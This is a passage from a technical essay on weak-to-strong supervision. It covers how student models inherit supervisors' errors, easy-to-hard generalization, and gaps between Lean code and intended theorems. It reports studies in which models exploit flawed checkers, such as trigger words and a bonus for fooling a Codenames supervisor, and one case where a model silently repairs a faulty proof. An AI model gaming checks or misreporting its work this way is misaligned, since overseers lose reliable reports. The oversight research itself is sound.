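| S-E-F-G-T | 4 | 6 km | 6 min | yes | intended reading |
| S-H-I-J-T | 4 | 4 km | 12 min | yes | literal reading |
| S-K-L-T | 3 | 5 km | 5 min | no | supervisor modeling |
| S-M-T | 2 | 9 km | 9 min | yes | pretraining prior |

A single item of this kind distinguishes all four explanations, which no item from the clinic or the shop could do. The experimenter can have the generator discard any large map on which two of the rules agree.

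The two maps differ in both size and traffic speeds, but the generator can vary these separately. On a small map with non-uniform speeds, the supervisor is right and only the literal reading (and perhaps the prior) gives a wrong answer. On a large map with uniform speeds, the literal and intended readings agree and the supervisor is wrong. If a student chooses the shortest distance on small maps as well as large ones, the size of the map did not cause the mistake.

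The choice of training maps determines which faults the test can reveal. A student trained only on small maps has no evidence that its supervisor ignores one-way streets on large ones, so it could not reproduce this error even if it had learned to predict the supervisor's verdicts. To let the student learn the error, the experimenter has to include some large maps with the supervisor's labels. These maps should have uniform speeds so that they don't also teach the student to prefer time over distance. This step may be unnecessary with human supervisors, because pretraining text contains a lot of information about the mistakes people make.

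### Training on easy items only

If the experimenter leaves the large maps out of training, the design tests easy-to-hard generalization. The student trains on correct answers to easy items and is then tested on harder ones, as in some of the GENIES shifts. This corresponds to a developer who omits everything the supervisor cannot judge. The labels contain no errors for the student to copy, so the experiment tests whether good supervision of easy cases is enough to produce correct answers on hard ones.

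Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. They trained models on puzzles rated below cutoffs ranging from 800 to 1300, then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. On average, the models improved on the zero-shot baseline, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure because they apply to a whole sequence of moves, and the models had to find only the first.

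In language tasks, the same team defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. They kept every label correct and the number of training items fixed, and accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder items into the training set. Training only on easy items therefore generally lowers accuracy even when the supervisor makes no mistakes, though large models trained this way often did well.

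A more optimistic result came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters on questions ranging from third-grade science to college mathematics and physics. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (score after easy training − untrained score) / (score after hard training − untrained score)

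All three scores are for hard test items. For example, if the untrained model scores 40 percent, the model trained on easy items scores 47 percent, and the model trained on hard items scores 50 percent, then SGR is 7/10, or 0.7. Like differential elicitation in GENIES, SGR excludes what the student could already do before training.

SGR was usually between 0.7 and 1, sometimes with only ten easy examples in the prompt. It fell when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was very large. On college-level questions, it was 0.74 after training on eighth-grade questions and 0.57 after training on third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also found that, if hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, training on easy questions gives better results on hard questions than training on hard ones does once about 10 percent of the easy labels are wrong. A developer may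 therefore do better to leave out cases that the supervisor cannot label reliably.

Ten examples can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. To check whether the examples only showed the model what form an answer should take, they used trivial questions in the same format. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so format was not the whole explanation.

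In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) separated solving math problems from judging solutions. They used competition problems with five levels of difficulty and took human supervision only from levels 1 to 3. They trained some models on this supervision to write solutions and others, called evaluators, to score them, usually step by step. They then used the evaluators either to choose among many solutions or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

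Using the evaluators to choose among solutions helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, which suggests that their judgment carried over to levels they had not trained on. Reinforcement learning helped less on hard problems than on easy ones. In one comparison, a model with seven billion parameters went from 28.2 to 45.4 percent on easy problems but only from 12.2 to 14.9 percent on hard ones, which is roughly seven more of the test's about 260 hard problems. The study's best model of this size scored 34.0 percent across all levels, slightly above an earlier model that had trained on every level, but it too gained mostly on easy problems.

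### Disputes over difficulty

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) disputes these optimistic conclusions. The team estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty β, and the difference θ − β determines the probability of a correct answer. The formula is the same one that turns the difference between two reward model scores into a predicted preference. The team sorted each benchmark into ten bins by difficulty, trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighboring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Some models scored lower than they had before this training. The pattern was similar for seven models with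 between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Hase and colleagues compared easy training data with hard training data, whereas Kordi and colleagues reported the gain over the untrained model. On one science benchmark, training on one difficulty bin almost never improved results on another, so there was little gain for easy training data to recover. The difference in measurement does not explain the cases where training made a model worse.

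The teams also defined difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as grade level, correlate weakly at best with difficulty for models. They regard this as a flaw in the earlier studies, whose hard sets probably included many questions that are easy for models. But the human measure is the relevant one for a test of supervision, because supervisors' competence depends on what they find hard. If the two kinds of difficulty are nearly unrelated, many of the cases people cannot check may be no harder for the student than those they can check.

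A large drop in accuracy on hard items does not by itself show what caused it. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest level of mathematics problems scored 97.5 percent on that level and 32.5 percent on the hardest. Almost any model would show a drop like this on hard problems, so the result has to be compared with an untrained baseline and a ceiling. A model trained on the hardest level performed well at every level, which suggests that the choice of training data caused at least some of the drop.

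In all these experiments, each hard item has one correct answer and the instruction has one reading. They are like versions of the courier's maps with more junctions but the same speed on every street, so the quickest route is also the shortest. They can show how far a student's competence extends beyond its supervisor's, but not which route the student would choose if the two differed.

### New items and new knowledge

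Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen some of the test questions, with answers, during pretraining. Randomly generating new maps for the experiment solves that problem for individual items, because their routes have never been published. But pretraining text still contains many explanations of how to find shortest paths, and a student can apply them without learning anything from its supervisor.

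The chess experiments had the same limitation. Burns and colleagues' student models had seen whole games during pretraining, all between fairly strong players (rated 1800 or above). The games showed the moves people played, which were not always the best ones. The students therefore had no list of puzzle solutions to recall, but they already knew a lot about chess.

Burns and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge that no human label had supplied when they used AlexNet to supervise two DINO networks, with 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The stronger network gave the performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.42 reported earlier. With the weaker one, the student scored 60.7 percent against a ceiling of 63.7 percent, for a PGR of 0.58. Neither network had seen category names, so AlexNet's flawed labels were enough to connect the names to differences between images that the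 networks already represented.

An experimenter can make the map task less familiar by inventing a traffic rule, for example that a courier who has crossed a bridge may not cross another for the next three streets. No pretrained habit would then give the right route, but the student would have to learn the rule from the instruction or the labels, so the test would partly measure how well the student learns new rules. Running both versions would show how much of a student's success depends on familiar material.

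### Mathematics that a computer checks

In mathematics, a program can check answers that people cannot. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. The code compiles if and only if every step of the proof follows. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, far more than anyone could read. A developer can use Lean to supervise a model by rewarding it for any proof that compiles.

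Lean's competence covers proofs but not the choice of what to prove. It confirms the formal statement at the head of the code, which may differ from the theorem someone had in mind. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write it in Lean is

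for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove or disprove that line of code. On the literal reading, the zeros disprove it, and Lean would accept the disproof. On the intended reading, the model should point out that the line leaves out the word "positive" and work on the corrected statement. Formal statements often fail to capture what their authors meant, so the experimenter doesn't have to contrive a difference between the two readings, as they do with "shortest".

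This could become an instruction set of the kind described in the previous section. In training, every formal statement would match its theorem, so any proof that Lean accepts would satisfy both readings. In the test, each statement would have a small flaw that makes it easy to prove or disprove. The experimenter would add the flaw to a correct statement, so the intended theorem would be known from the start. Fermat's theorem would be a poor choice, because a model would recognize it from pretraining and correct the line from memory.

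Statements can also be too long for a human supervisor to check. The Xena Project reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The crucial definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, take about 5,600 lines. A flaw in one of these definitions could change what the theorem means without stopping the proof from compiling.

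OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results shows why it is important to check whether formal code states a paper's main theorem. About 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code had code that did not. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, while its code proves a corollary of that conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and the Xena Project's impression is that some of the formal versions were unfinished. So these cases are not evidence that a model chose easier statements to satisfy the checker.

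A similar problem arises when someone wants to check an argument and not only its conclusion. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 that product is −1 and p(0) is 1. They asked for this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The result is true and Lean accepts the code, but a user who wanted to know whether the original argument worked could wrongly conclude that it did.

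No model could have fully met the request, because a faithful version of a wrong argument does not compile, and repairing the argument was reasonable if the user only wanted the result. One exchange also can't show how often models do this. But the example would be easy to turn into a test. The experimenter would state the user's purpose, insert known errors into many proofs, and count how often the student reports the error, repairs it openly, or repairs it without comment.

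Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version. They found places where the code proves a weaker intermediate estimate than the paper states, or proves a different one by another method, though the code still proves the theorem. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. So although a program can check any formal proof, none can determine in every case what a mathematical text was meant to say. The ground truth about intent has to come from a person or from how the experimenter constructed the item.

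### The vagueness of real requests

The main objection to computable tasks is that they remove what makes intent hard to follow. To compute the courier's route, the experimenter had to reduce the company's wishes to the fewest minutes on legal streets. A real dispatcher might accept two extra minutes to avoid a bumpy road that would spill the soup, and might not think of this until someone asked. The student in the experiment only has to choose among a few exact rules. It could pick the right one every time and still misjudge requests whose purpose nobody can write as a formula.

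A poor result would also be hard to interpret. A student might choose the shortest distance on an abstract map because the task resembles a textbook exercise, but correctly infer what a person with a hot meal wants when the same request comes in an ordinary message.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that format matters. The researchers used planning problems in which some steps must wait for others, as in a recipe, and the model has to give the shortest possible total time. A program can compute the answer by finding the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. The researchers presented the same kind of problem in plain language, as a graph and as computer code, and trained models on one format at a time.

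Most training methods that used only small problems also improved results on larger ones in the same format, but the gains often disappeared when the format changed. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on graphs, did not recognize the same structure in a plain-language problem and added up the times of all the steps. A student could likewise learn to find the intended route on a map but fail to apply this to a request in prose.

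The models in this experiment had at most eight billion parameters. Lin and colleagues left out larger ones because they already did reasonably well on the task without training. The failure to transfer may therefore be much less common in current models. The failure was also one of ability, since the small model did not know how to solve the problem in prose. A test of intent needs a student that can find both the intended and the literal answer.

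Experimenters can fix this by pairing each computable task with less formal versions, changing one thing at a time. The courier's map could first appear as a list of streets, then as a dispatcher's message describing the same streets. A program can still compute the answers for both. A further version could ask for something no formula can define, such as a nurse's schedule of home visits. The experimenter would interview the nurse beforehand to learn what the schedule is for, and experts would judge the results.

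Students may need some training in the less formal versions. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model trained first on graphs and then on plain language answered 78.2 percent of the plain-language problems correctly, compared with 69.8 percent for one trained only on plain language. Reversing the order lowered the score to 43.1 percent. For a test of intent, the plain-language training items should be easy ones for which every reading gives the same answer, so that they teach the student to recognize the task without showing it which reading to follow.

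The experimenter could then train perhaps thirty students in different ways and record how often each one follows the intended reading in each version. If mostly the same students follow it on maps and on the nurse's schedules, researchers can use maps for most of their work and pay experts only for occasional checks. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, researchers can learn little from maps about how students handle ordinary requests, however precise the measurements are.

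## Controlled changes to the supervisor's errors

When the supervisor is a program, as in the courier task, the experimenter decides which cases it gets wrong. The experimenter can then train several copies of one student on label sets that differ only in which items are wrongly labeled, not in how many. The supervisor's accuracy and the strong ceiling are the same for every copy. So apart from the usual variation between training runs, any difference in performance gap recovered (PGR) must come from the error structure, meaning which cases the supervisor gets wrong and how well the student can predict them.

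### Four kinds of wrong label

Suppose the courier's supervisor says whether a proposed route is the quickest legal one, and 30 percent of its labels are wrong. The errors could be of several kinds:

| Kind of error | Proposed route | Correct label | Supervisor's label | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The quickest legal route on a small map | yes | no | A random number generator picked this item |
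| Systematic | A route that breaks a one-way rule on a large map | no | yes | The supervisor ignores one-way streets on every large map |
| Shared with the student | A slow route with very few streets | no | yes | The supervisor prefers routes with few streets, and so does the student before training |
| Adversarial | A route that the ceiling model is almost certain is right | yes | no | The experimenter reversed the labels the ceiling model was surest of |

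The kinds can overlap. A preference for few streets, for example, is systematic as well as shared.

Random errors do the least harm because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones in every group of maps that the student can tell apart from the others. If e is the share of wrong labels in such a group, the rule that best fits the labels gives correct answers throughout the group when e is below one half and wrong answers when e is above it. With random errors, e is about 0.3 in every group, so a student with enough data could get every map right. If all the errors instead fall on large maps with one-way streets, which make up 30 percent of the data, e is 1 for those maps. A student that fits its labels perfectly then gets all those maps wrong and scores 70 percent. If the ceiling is 100 percent, PGR is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

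The result depends on which patterns in the supervisor's errors the student can detect, since any other pattern is effectively random to it. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's error is twice as large in one case as in the other.

### Supervisors the student can reproduce exactly

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They ran questions from SciQ, a science dataset, through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family, which turned each question into a long list of numbers. The supervisor probe used only the first k numbers and the student probe used more of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly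 labeled questions and labeled 13,000 others for the student.

The students improved very little on these supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels much more often than the labels were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' errors. Agreement was still below 100 percent, probably because the students were trained on limited data with a mild penalty on large weights.

The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with ground-truth labels, flipping some at random until the accuracy matched that of the original supervisors. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

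In a third version, the team randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. A student that used the whole list was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. For example, if the supervisor's labels were 75 percent accurate and the flips lowered that to 65 percent, the student would be about 75 percent accurate.

That student's PGR, measured against the labels it trained on, would be positive even if it had learned all of the supervisor's systematic errors. Human labels contain careless slips as well as misunderstandings, so a student that beats its human supervisors may only have removed the slips, and may still give the answers the supervisors would give when they are careful. An experimenter can check for this by having people judge the same items several times and comparing the student with their most common answer.

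### Six label sets with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues next trained full language models on six sets of labels for each dataset. One set contained a small model's real labels. For the other five, they started from ground truth and flipped as many labels as the small model had got wrong. They chose which to flip at random, from the longest prompts, from the shortest prompts, from the items the ceiling model was least sure about, or from the items it got right most confidently.

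PGR varied widely between the six sets even though all had the same error rate. Students easily overcame some kinds of error, including random flips. Burns and colleagues caution that such errors are a poor stand-in for human ones, so an experimenter could obtain a high PGR just by choosing a kind of error that students easily overcome.

The sets also differed in how training progressed. Students trained on the small model's labels often learned the supervisor's errors only later in training, as on the reward modeling task. They learned the errors much faster when these were on the longest prompts. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. An experimenter can track how quickly a student learns the errors by recording, at regular intervals, how often it gives the wrong label on mislabeled items. Errors that the student learns early are easy for it to predict.

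The length-based sets show how little a student can infer about intent from the labels alone. If all the labels on long prompts are reversed, the labels fit two interpretations equally well. The supervisor may have wanted the student to judge whether an answer is correct but mislabeled the long prompts, or may have wanted the student to reverse the verdict whenever the prompt is long. As with the shop's short tables, only something outside the labels could lead a student to prefer the first interpretation.

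Burns and colleagues also tried an extreme case. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could copy the answer without having to predict it. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8, and varied a lot between tasks. Students will therefore copy a supervisor when copying is trivial. But the prompts for the test items also included the supervisor's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how readily students would learn to predict a supervisor's errors without being given its answers.

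Burns and colleagues added random noise to the small model's labels, which made the supervisor's errors harder to predict, but the students did not end up more accurate. They matched the labels less closely, especially early in training, but the labels still contained the small model's systematic errors.

### Errors in automatic rewards

Error structure also matters in reinforcement learning, where the student's own responses determine which of the supervisor's errors it meets. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to write short programs. For each problem the model wrote several programs, the checker ran three tests on each, and training favored the programs that scored above the average for that problem. In four versions of the experiment the checker reversed 10 percent of the test results, but grouped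 the reversals differently:

| What the checker reversed together | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (correct results) | 0.884 |
| Every result for a problem | 0.883 |
| One test's results for all the programs | 0.881 |
| All of one program's results | 0.863 |
| Single results, independently | 0.852 |

The score is roughly the average share of tests passed, and the model scored 0.487 before training. Most of the noisy versions had only two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

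Reversing every result for a problem makes the best program score worst, so training pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. This happens with probability p, and otherwise the push is correct, so the average push is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 0.1, the average push is still in the right direction and 80 percent as strong. Reversing only one program's results changes how it compares with the others, which distorts training in less predictable ways.

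The checker resampled its errors each time it saw a problem, so the model could not learn to predict them. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not model persistent blind spots, which are the more likely fault in a supervisor working beyond its competence.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. One model learned to solve 72 percent of a set of mathematics problems when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 76 percent when the checker was correct. Another model collapsed when the checker reversed 30 percent, so tolerance of random errors differs between models.

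Errors that a student can trigger are much more damaging. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When the checker instead wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little by using it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the model already used it by chance.

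Errors shared with the student have a different effect. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used wrong answers from base models as training labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on a mathematics test fell as the share of these labels rose, and was 9 points lower when they made up the whole set. About 16 percent of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, so such errors may reduce accuracy by more than this.

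### Rewarding a student for finding the flaw

An experimenter can reward the student for finding adversarial errors, rather than choose them in advance. Researchers did this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The student, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it reached a forbidden one. The true score was the number of good words the program guessed.

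The supervisor was another program, which estimated this score but had a deliberate flaw, such as ignoring one of the four forbidden words. A version without the flaw supplied a reference score. In training, the student's reward was

R = S + α(S − T),

where S is the supervisor's score, T is the reference score and α sets how much the student gains by fooling the supervisor. Suppose α is 0.375. A sound clue that gets 3 from both programs earns a reward of 3. A clue that gets 2.9 from the supervisor and 2.2 from the reference earns 2.9 + 0.375 × 0.7, or about 3.16, so training favors the worse clue.

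With α at 0.375, the true score fell by about 0.65 words, while the supervisor's score fell by only about 0.05. The researchers then had the student list the words its clue was meant to suggest, so that the supervisor only had to check that list. With the list, they needed a more serious flaw and an α of 0.75 to lower the true score by even 0.3 words.

These numbers measure how much quality a student can give up without the supervisor's score reflecting the loss. They describe the supervisor's flaw and the method of supervision, and can help an experimenter choose between methods. They do not measure how often a student would exploit the flaw without an explicit bonus for fooling the supervisor, since the reward includes one. Some exploitation seems to occur even without the bonus. When the researchers removed it but kept the flaw, the true score tended to level off while the supervisor's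 score kept rising. A student trained with the bonus could also serve as a positive control, because the experimenter knows that it exploits the supervisor.

### Errors caused by misleading backgrounds

Real supervisors often make systematic errors because they rely on a clue that usually works. A person who has seen cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts may mistake a cow on sand for a camel. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied supervisors of this kind on four sets of images. In three sets, the background usually matched the correct label, and in the fourth, a person's age usually matched their gender. Images in which the usual match failed were the minority images. They made up 5 percent of the original training data in Waterbirds, which mostly pairs water birds with water and land birds with land.

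The team varied the share of minority images separately in the supervisor's training data and in the images it labeled for the student. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students improved on it more as their own images became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data, giving students more minority images reduced their improvement over it.

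The second result is surprising because balanced data usually helps a model ignore misleading backgrounds. The likely reason is that this supervisor mislabels many minority images, and a balanced set contains far more of these images. The student then sees many wrong labels that follow a simple rule. Balancing the data therefore changed both the share of wrong labels and their structure. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing each set with one that has the same number of random errors.

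Liu and colleagues retrained each student on only the images it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes it less for confidently disagreeing with a label. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the selection removed a disproportionate number of minority images, so part of the improvement came from leaving out cases that the supervisor judged badly.

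### Supervisors labeling unfamiliar data

Unfamiliar data can also cause systematic errors. Besides the distorted images on which students often did worse than their supervisors, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested photographs from new wildlife cameras, tissue samples from other hospitals and satellite images from other periods. The supervisor was AlexNet and the student used a DINO network, as in the image experiment by Burns and colleagues. PGR was about 0.6 on ordinary images but averaged 0.02 on the three unfamiliar sets, where the students were only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than their supervisors.

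The effect was much weaker in a language task. PGR was 0.22 when a supervisor trained on helpfulness judged which responses were more harmless. It was 0.23 when the supervisor had been trained on harmlessness, although the student in the second case had a third as much training data. On the image tasks, the supervisor's accuracy fell when the data was unfamiliar, so these results reflect both a higher error rate and a different error structure.

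*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes using several supervisors and learning during training how much weight to give each. The student starts with items that all the supervisors agree on. With three supervisors, average PGR on the unfamiliar images rose to 0.16. The method treats agreement as a sign that a label is right, but agreement is a weaker sign the more errors the supervisors share.

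### Errors that models have in common

Language models share many of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. Suppose that on yes/no questions one model is right 70 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. With unrelated errors they would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 81 percent, κ is 0.19/0.38, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

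Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less from weak supervision when their errors already resembled the supervisor's (correlation −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the team controlled for differences in accuracy. The team notes that it did not establish causation, because there is no known way to make a model's errors less similar without also changing its abilities. Controlled labels avoid that problem because the experimenter can change the errors in the labels without changing either model.

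More capable models tend to share more errors. The same work found this among 130 models on two benchmarks, even when it compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

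Adding more supervisors therefore helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though with unrelated errors this would have happened on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions and the best single model on 90 percent. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

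Choosing a supervisor from a different family of models is an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p and u and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of items that both get wrong is

pu + ρ√(p(1 − p)u(1 − u)).

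The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and changing the correlation affects only the second term. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes on 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another type of probe.

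People and models can share errors as well. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on everyday problems that differed by a single word. Both usually answered correctly when a bowl of soup would get warmer, but did worse when the soup was on a table and would get colder. A student that repeats a human mistake may therefore have been making it before supervision.

### A test with measured human mistakes

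The most informative version of this experiment would use mistakes people have made on items they find hard. It would vary how closely those mistakes match the student's own, while keeping the number of mistakes fixed.

Suppose ten people judge each item without a model's help, deciding, for example, which of two shortened leases better serves the tenant. On many hard items, some of the ten will be right and others wrong. The experimenter can use any one of their judgments as the label, which makes it possible to build several label sets from the same items. In every set, nearly all the labels on easy items are right and 40 percent of those on hard items are wrong. To raise the correlation between the label errors and the student's own errors, the experimenter uses people's wrong judgments more often on items that the student got wrong before training. The sets should match in how common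 the chosen mistakes are among the ten people, because a mistake that seven of them make is easier to predict than one that only one of them makes.

The experimenter labels the hard test items by the same procedure but keeps these labels from the student. The result to record is the share of the wrong labels on these items that the student repeats. Suppose the untrained student is wrong on 25 percent of the hard items, and training on ground truth would correct 60 percent of its errors wherever they fall. Suppose also that a student which models its supervisor can predict 80 percent of people's mistakes. The formula from Gorbett and colleagues then gives these curves:

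| Correlation between people's errors and the untrained student's | Intent generalization | Pretraining prior | Supervisor modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 36% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 46% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 57% | 80% |

A low curve close to the ceiling model's would indicate intent generalization. Even this curve would rise a little, because some items are too hard for the student however it is trained. A curve that is high even at zero correlation would indicate supervisor modeling, since the student would be repeating mistakes it had no tendency to make before training. If the student kept the answers it already favored, the curve would start low and rise steeply.

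No single level of correlation separates all three explanations well. At zero, supervisor modeling stands out, but intent generalization and the pretraining prior differ by only 15 points. At 0.6, those two are easier to tell apart, but the gap between the prior and supervisor modeling is less than half as large as at zero. With 300 hard test items, each set would contain 120 wrong labels, and chance could shift a measured share by up to about 9 points. That is precise enough to distinguish the curves, though a student that follows different rules on different items would fall between them.

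As in the lease experiment, the experimenter needs a control for the harm that any wrong labels can do. The experimenter could train further copies on sets with the same number of errors on the hard items, but placed at random. If these copies give the same wrong answers as people as often as the students do, the students have not learned anything specific to people's mistakes.

Some suitable data already exists. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 multiple-choice questions from educational assessments, with records of which wrong options students chose most. On average, 60.5 percent of students answered correctly. Current models probably get very few of these questions wrong, so this data could cover only the low end of the range of correlations. Higher correlations require tasks on which the model being tested still makes many mistakes, and the experimenter would have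 to collect human judgments on those tasks and pay experts for the ground truth.

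## Mathematical results on which errors a student inherits

The experiments with altered labels showed that two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Researchers have explained why for models simple enough to analyze mathematically. Most of these models predict a number, and their error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

### The misfit inequality

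Suppose a model predicts how many minutes each of a courier company's deliveries will take. Its predictions for all the deliveries form a vector, and the squared distance between two such vectors measures how much two sets of predictions differ. Let g be the vector of true times, w the supervisor's labels and s the student's predictions after training. The misfit is ‖s − w‖², the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

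‖s − g‖² ≤ ‖w − g‖² − ‖s − w‖².

The student's error is therefore at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The result assumes that the student learns the predictions closest to w among all those it can represent. It also assumes that this set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Linear functions of fixed features form a convex set, so the result can apply when developers train only a network's last layer.

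The proof is short. Because the set is convex and contains both s and g, it also contains every point s + t(g − s) with t between 0 and 1. None of these points is closer to w than s is, so

‖s + t(g − s) − w‖² ≥ ‖s − w‖².

Expanding the left side and canceling gives

2t (g − s)·(s − w) + t²‖g − s‖² ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves (g − s)·(s − w) ≥ 0. The supervisor's error expands to

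‖g − w‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − w‖² + 2(g − s)·(s − w).

The last term cannot be negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

For an example with numbers, put the truth at the origin and let the supervisor's labels be (3, 4), which gives a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. The first coordinate might stand for overestimating long trips, and the second for adding time whenever a certain driver is on duty. If the student's data doesn't show who is driving, the student can only move along the first axis, and the closest it can get to the labels is (3, 0). Other students would end up elsewhere:

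| What the student can represent | Student's predictions | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first axis | (3, 0) | 16 | 9 |
| The first axis, from −1 to 1 | (1, 0) | 20 | 1 |
| The second axis | (0, 4) | 9 | 16 |
| The whole plane | (3, 4) | 0 | 25 |

In the second row, the inequality guarantees only that the student's error is at most 25 − 20 = 5, and the actual error is lower. In the last row, the student also sees who is driving, so it can reproduce the labels exactly. It therefore inherits the whole error, and its predictions are worse than they were without that information.

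A large misfit is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. Suppose the true vector is (0, 4) and the supervisor predicts it exactly. A student that can only predict vectors along the first axis then predicts (0, 0). The misfit is again 16, but now all of it is the student's error. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the weak and strong models in their simulations, which turned the gain into a loss of about the same size.

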